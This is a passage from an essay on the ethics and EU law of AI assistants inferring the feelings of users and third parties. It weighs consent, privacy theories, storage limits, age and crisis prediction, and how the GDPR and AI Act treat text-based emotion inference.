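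*Measuring Personal Information Exposure* proposes replacing the single agreement at the start with privacy information during the conversation. The assistant might say, "You sound hurt. Shall I take that into account?" By then it has already inferred that Mara is hurt, so she can consent only to the use of that inference. Being asked about every inference would also be tiresome. Monteiro and colleagues' participants rated 37 of the 215 inferences as uncomfortable and either clearly right or clearly wrong, so asking about all of them would have meant four or five needless questions for every useful one. The ratio would be worse in ordinary use, because the tool had picked about half of the inferences for their sensitivity. Seeing an inference can also be upsetting, as it was for a participant whom the tool reminded of a hard time spent caring for someone while studying.

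Consent therefore works better for particular uses of an inference than for the inference itself. The assistant needn't ask before noticing that Mara is hurt, but it should ask before recording this or using it for anything besides the note.

### A friend who notices

Suppose Mara shows the draft to her friend Lena, who sees at once that Mara is hurt. Nobody thinks Lena needed permission to notice this. She couldn't help it, and neither can a language model. Anyone who objects to the model's inference but not to Lena's has to explain the difference.

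One difference is scale. Lena follows the moods of perhaps a dozen people, while a company's model may process those of millions. This doesn't by itself wrong Mara, who is no worse off when the system also reads a stranger's messages. But scale allows a company to compare its users and find the most susceptible ones. It also multiplies mistakes. If Lena takes short replies for anger, she misjudges a few friends, but a popular model that makes the same error misjudges everyone who writes like Jonas.

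Storage is a weaker objection than it seems. Lena, too, may remember Mara's worst week for decades. A company's record is more exact and easier to search, and it can leak or end up in court, but these problems arise only in systems designed to keep records.

The objection that a company profits from what it infers also depends on whether the inference serves the person it is about. A therapist earns a living by working out how people feel, and clients don't mind because the therapist uses the knowledge to help them. Monteiro and colleagues' participants distinguished fairly sharply between uses of an inference. Their average comfort was 3.75 out of 5 when the AI platform used it to improve conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it, and 2.34 when outside programs used it to take actions. The difference in whom an inference serves holds up best, and it would count against Lena too if she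 told an advertiser that Mara was lonely.

Lena also shows something of herself. Mara can see from Lena's face when she has noticed something, and can change the subject. An assistant gives no such sign unless its designers provide one. Mara needs to be able to tell what the other party has noticed, and a dashboard like TalkTuner could show her at least some of it. The exchange doesn't have to be equal, since therapists don't usually share their own troubles either.

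### Whether an inference can wrong anyone

Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, defends the most permissive view. His "Inference Principle" holds that anyone who obtains information legitimately can infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. In an earlier draft of the paper, Mainz explains that someone who has waived her right over the original information has no privacy complaint about what others conclude from it. An inference drawn from stolen letters might still violate privacy. Mara willingly showed the assistant her draft, so on this view it can conclude that she is hurt.

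The view is attractive because the alternative seems to give Mara a say over what Lena may think. Mainz's opponents, including Rumbold and Wilson, hold that inferring things from information people have made public can violate their privacy. Suppose a company wants to know what is in Mara's diary. It could secretly photograph the pages, or analyse her messages and predict the contents almost perfectly. She would be equally exposed either way, so it seems odd that only the photographs would wrong her. Mainz could reply that the photographs take something she had kept private, while the prediction uses only what she had disclosed. But then Mara's protection shrinks whenever models improve, even if she discloses nothing more. This is a serious objection to Mainz's view, but it applies only to predictions about as reliable as reading the diary, and a guess that she is hurt is far less reliable.

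Even if Mainz is right, he has shown only that such inferences don't violate a right to privacy. A company that uses Mara's loneliness to keep her online manipulates her, whether or not it violated her privacy by inferring that she was lonely.

In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right to mental privacy, mainly because of devices that record brain activity. It would protect thoughts and feelings directly, which is appealing because a person's thoughts are the last thing she can keep to herself. But applied to ordinary text, the right would prohibit too much, because Lena would violate it by reading the draft attentively. Its defenders could limit it to methods that bypass what a person chooses to express. It would then suit brain scanners better than writing assistants, since Mara chose her words, even if she didn't choose everything they revealed.

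Another theory helps to separate noticing from prying. *Inquiry, the Alignment Challenge, the Risk View, and the Right to Privacy* (Lundgren, 2026) examines Lauritz Aastrup Munch's "inquiry account", which is meant to explain how someone can violate a person's right to privacy without reducing her privacy. For example, a snoop might open Mara's diary and find it blank. If the wrong lies in the inquiry rather than in what it finds, an assistant that notices Mara's hurt while helping with her note does nothing wrong, but a program that searches her old messages for signs of loneliness might well wrong her, even if it finds none.

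Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should move in a way that fits the setting in which a person shared it. As Monteiro and colleagues summarise it, this fit depends on the type of information, the social context, who receives it and the terms on which they receive it. The assistant can properly use its inference that Mara is hurt to word a note to her brother, but if the company passed that inference to an advertiser, it would break the terms on which she had shown the assistant her draft. The theory also fits the objections of 12 of the 18 participants to inferences that fell outside their main use of ChatGPT. One of them used it for work and saw no need for it to remember anything about family.

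The main difficulty is that hardly any settled norms exist for chatbots, and companies help to create them. If companies sold users' inferred moods for ten years, people might come to expect it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes accounts of what is protected as private from accounts of what ought to be, and surveys of users' comfort are evidence only about what is protected. Nissenbaum answers that a new practice must also serve the purposes of its setting, and selling Mara's mood does not help with her note. Contextual integrity is the most useful of these theories to designers because it lets them judge each use of an inference separately.

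### Jonas, who agreed to nothing

When Mara pastes in her brother Jonas's message, "I didn't see it. Saturday is fine", and asks what he meant, the assistant has to interpret someone who isn't using it. Jonas hasn't accepted any terms and can't correct a mistake. This is the main consent problem for the support option, because an assistant that supports human interaction often has to interpret third parties.

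Mainz's principle doesn't clearly favour the company here. Jonas sent his message to Mara, and she can't waive his right to privacy. Whether the company obtained the message legitimately depends on whether she was entitled to pass it on. People often show their relatives' messages to friends, and few would call that a violation, but the friend doesn't usually make a permanent copy.

A single sentence can direct a model's attention to a particular person's mind. In *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues (2025) made models begin their answers with a sentence about putting themselves in a named character's shoes. On questions about what people in a conversation believed, wanted or felt, this raised the accuracy of Llama-3-8B, a small open model, from 54.9% to 67.5%. Most of the gain came from reasoning before answering, since an opening about thinking step by step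 raised accuracy to 64.0%. But when the researchers replaced the character's name with "others", the method's accuracy fell by more than half. The model is old and the people were characters in a test, but the method needs no cooperation from the person whose mind is being inferred. Shinoda and colleagues warn of systems that predict mental states in schools or workplaces without consent.

Jonas can't protect himself by avoiding AI. Munch and Mainz, in *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, discuss how information that people share about themselves can reveal things about others. Suppose twenty people know Jonas well, and each independently has a 20% chance of discussing him with the same assistant. The chance that at least one of them does so is

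1 − 0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.99

On average, four of them would. If the company kept a profile of Jonas, it could combine his sister's complaint, a colleague's suspicion that he is looking for another job, and a friend's worry about his debts. The company would then have a fuller picture of him than any of them, and he wouldn't know the profile existed.

Requiring consent from both people works when both want to take part, as with SAMI's opt-in or a joint conversation between Mara and Jonas. As a general rule it would be a mistake, because it would let Jonas veto Mara's request for advice about him. Nobody can veto what his sister asks her friends, and a violent partner would use such a veto.

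Notice is less demanding for everyone than consent. Mara could tell Jonas, "I asked an AI what you meant," and he could reply that he had only been answering her question. That would be honest and let him correct the interpretation. But he would learn of it too late to refuse, and he might wonder who had written her next message. Giving notice is good manners between siblings, but it could be dangerous with a violent partner, so a system shouldn't enforce it.

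Limits on storage are the best of these measures, because they protect Jonas without requiring his cooperation or preventing Mara from getting help. The assistant would use his message to answer her and then keep no record of what it had inferred about him. It wouldn't combine reports from different users or pass anything on. Mara would have to explain again next month that Jonas writes short messages even when he is happy. She could keep her own note of that, which would be much less intrusive than a record of what he supposedly feels.

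Deleting an inference doesn't undo the harm it has already caused, such as a quarrel Mara might start if the assistant wrongly tells her that Jonas is annoyed. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) suggests asking three questions about any system that infers mental states: whether its predictions could harm someone, whether or not they are accurate; whether that person can seek recourse; and whether people generally know that such inference may take place. Jonas has no recourse against a company he doesn't know is involved. He can correct the mistake only through Mara, so the assistant should tell her how unsure it is and encourage her to ask him.

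### Inferring without asking, to protect the user

Some protective inferences would be useless if people could refuse them. A fourteen-year-old who has given a false date of birth is unlikely to let a company estimate her age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that estimates age from how long an account has existed, when the person is usually active, how usage changes over time and the user's stated age. According to OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections*, ChatGPT defaults to its version for under-18s when the evidence is unclear.

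Some adults will therefore get the restricted version. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that OpenAI emails users whose accounts move to the teen version, prompts them to verify their age, and removes the restrictions once they prove they are 18 or over. TechRound's *ChatGPT age prediction* adds that adults can avoid the prediction altogether by verifying their age. An outside company, Persona, checks a selfie or identity document and deletes it within seven days. So an adult who doesn't want OpenAI to infer her age has to disclose something more sensitive to another company. That is awkward, but the system otherwise does fairly well on the three questions about harm, recourse and awareness, because OpenAI tells users what has happened and adults can reverse a mistake.

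Detecting a crisis is harder to justify, because it means inferring a mental state and the consequences may be irreversible. OpenAI says that ChatGPT recognises distress and guides people towards professional care when appropriate. A user can ignore a helpline number, so offering one on fairly weak evidence does little harm. TechRound reports that parents can also receive alerts when the system detects signs of acute distress in a teenager. An alert may save a life, but it cannot be taken back, and it may make matters worse if the distress is about something that happened at home.

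*Seeing Is Not Knowing* (2026), a study of inference from young people's private messages, distinguishes two risks. A system may infer something true that the person didn't intend to reveal, or it may attribute a mental state to them that the evidence doesn't support. An alert to a parent can pass on either kind of inference, so a system should need much stronger evidence to send one than to offer a helpline number.

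Inferring users' mental states without their consent is justified only to protect them. A company that infers a user's distress to offer help has no excuse for also using that inference to choose advertisements.

### What European law covers

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains that an inference about an identifiable person is personal data under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Mara can therefore ask a company what it has inferred about her and have mistakes corrected. The company needs a lawful basis for using the inference, but consent is only one of several. It may instead rely on its contract with her or on a "legitimate interest" that outweighs hers.

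Companies generally need explicit consent or another specific exception to use certain kinds of data, including data about health, ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs and sexual orientation. Feelings aren't on the list, so the inference that Mara is hurt would be ordinary personal data, while the inference that she is depressed would probably count as health data. In a 2022 case about publishing the names of officials' partners, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that data can be sensitive even if they reveal such facts only indirectly. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* goes further, arguing that inferring a protected attribute unasked is unlawful whenever the person was never told their data would be used for that purpose. This position is untested.

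The GDPR also protects Jonas. A company that gets his data from someone else normally has to inform him, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. An assistant that knows him only as Mara's brother could hardly contact him, so in practice the company would rarely tell him.

These rules may change. EU member states agreed their position on a reform in October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they kept the existing definition of personal data, which the European Commission had wanted to narrow, and added safeguards under which companies could use sensitive data to train AI. The privacy campaign group noyb objects in *AI* that the text would presume a legitimate interest whenever companies use personal data for AI, so companies wouldn't have to ask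 for consent. This is an opponent's reading, and people would keep a right to object in specific cases. The reform isn't yet law, because negotiations with the European Parliament couldn't begin until Parliament had settled its own position.

The AI Act deals with emotions more directly. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. In other settings, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, and the duties for high-risk systems are planned to apply from 2 December 2027, according to Management Solutions' *Draft guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Organisations that use emotion recognition must also inform the people exposed to it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says they must do so by the person's first interaction with the system. The European Commission (2026) confirmed that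 the Act's transparency duties would apply from 2 August 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that giving notice doesn't by itself make the use lawful.

These rules generally don't cover text. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. The ban's wording doesn't mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the same limit to it for consistency. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferences from the way someone types but not from the content of written text. An employer could therefore use AI to infer that an employee is angry from what she types, but not from how she types it. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* overlooks this limit when it describes the ban as covering emotional and mental states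 in general. The guidelines don't bind courts, which could read the ban more broadly.

| Inference | Source | Data protection law | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mara is hurt | Her draft | Ordinary personal data | Not emotion recognition |
| Mara is depressed | Her draft | Probably health data | Not emotion recognition |
| Mara is hurt | Her voice | Usually ordinary personal data | High-risk, with a duty to inform her |
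| An employee is angry | Her emails | Ordinary personal data | Outside the ban |
| An employee is angry | Her voice | Usually ordinary personal data | Banned, with narrow exceptions |

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) don't classify language-based companion chatbots as high-risk in themselves, but a companion designed to infer emotions from voice or video calls could be high-risk. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it is unclear whether the Act's workplace ban on inferring emotions also covers intentions, such as a plan to resign, or systems that infer emotions only as a secondary function, such as a program that mainly transcribes meetings.

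The exclusion of text is hard to reconcile with the reasons for the ban, which are that inferences about emotion are unreliable and intrusive, and that workers and students have little power to object. These reasons also apply to an employer who scans staff emails for anger. But a ban on every inference from text would cover almost any office chatbot. Lawmakers could instead forbid employers to judge staff by their inferred emotions, whatever the source. Data protection law already fills part of the gap. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls, even though it did not classify the voice data as biometric.

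The ban also covers some tools that support human interaction. The Commission's guidelines prohibit systems that infer the emotional tone of a team's video calls, even though these systems are usually meant to improve social awareness and prevent conflict. But the guidelines allow emotion recognition that assists autistic employees or students, under the medical exception. Trainee teachers can also use it in role-play, provided the results don't affect their assessment.

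At home, the law does very little for Jonas. If Mara pastes in his message, the AI Act's duty to inform doesn't apply, because he typed it. If she plays the assistant a voice message from him, and the assistant is designed to judge his mood from his tone, the duty might apply, but Mara is exempt because her use is purely personal. Nobody has to tell Jonas unless the company itself counts as deploying the system.
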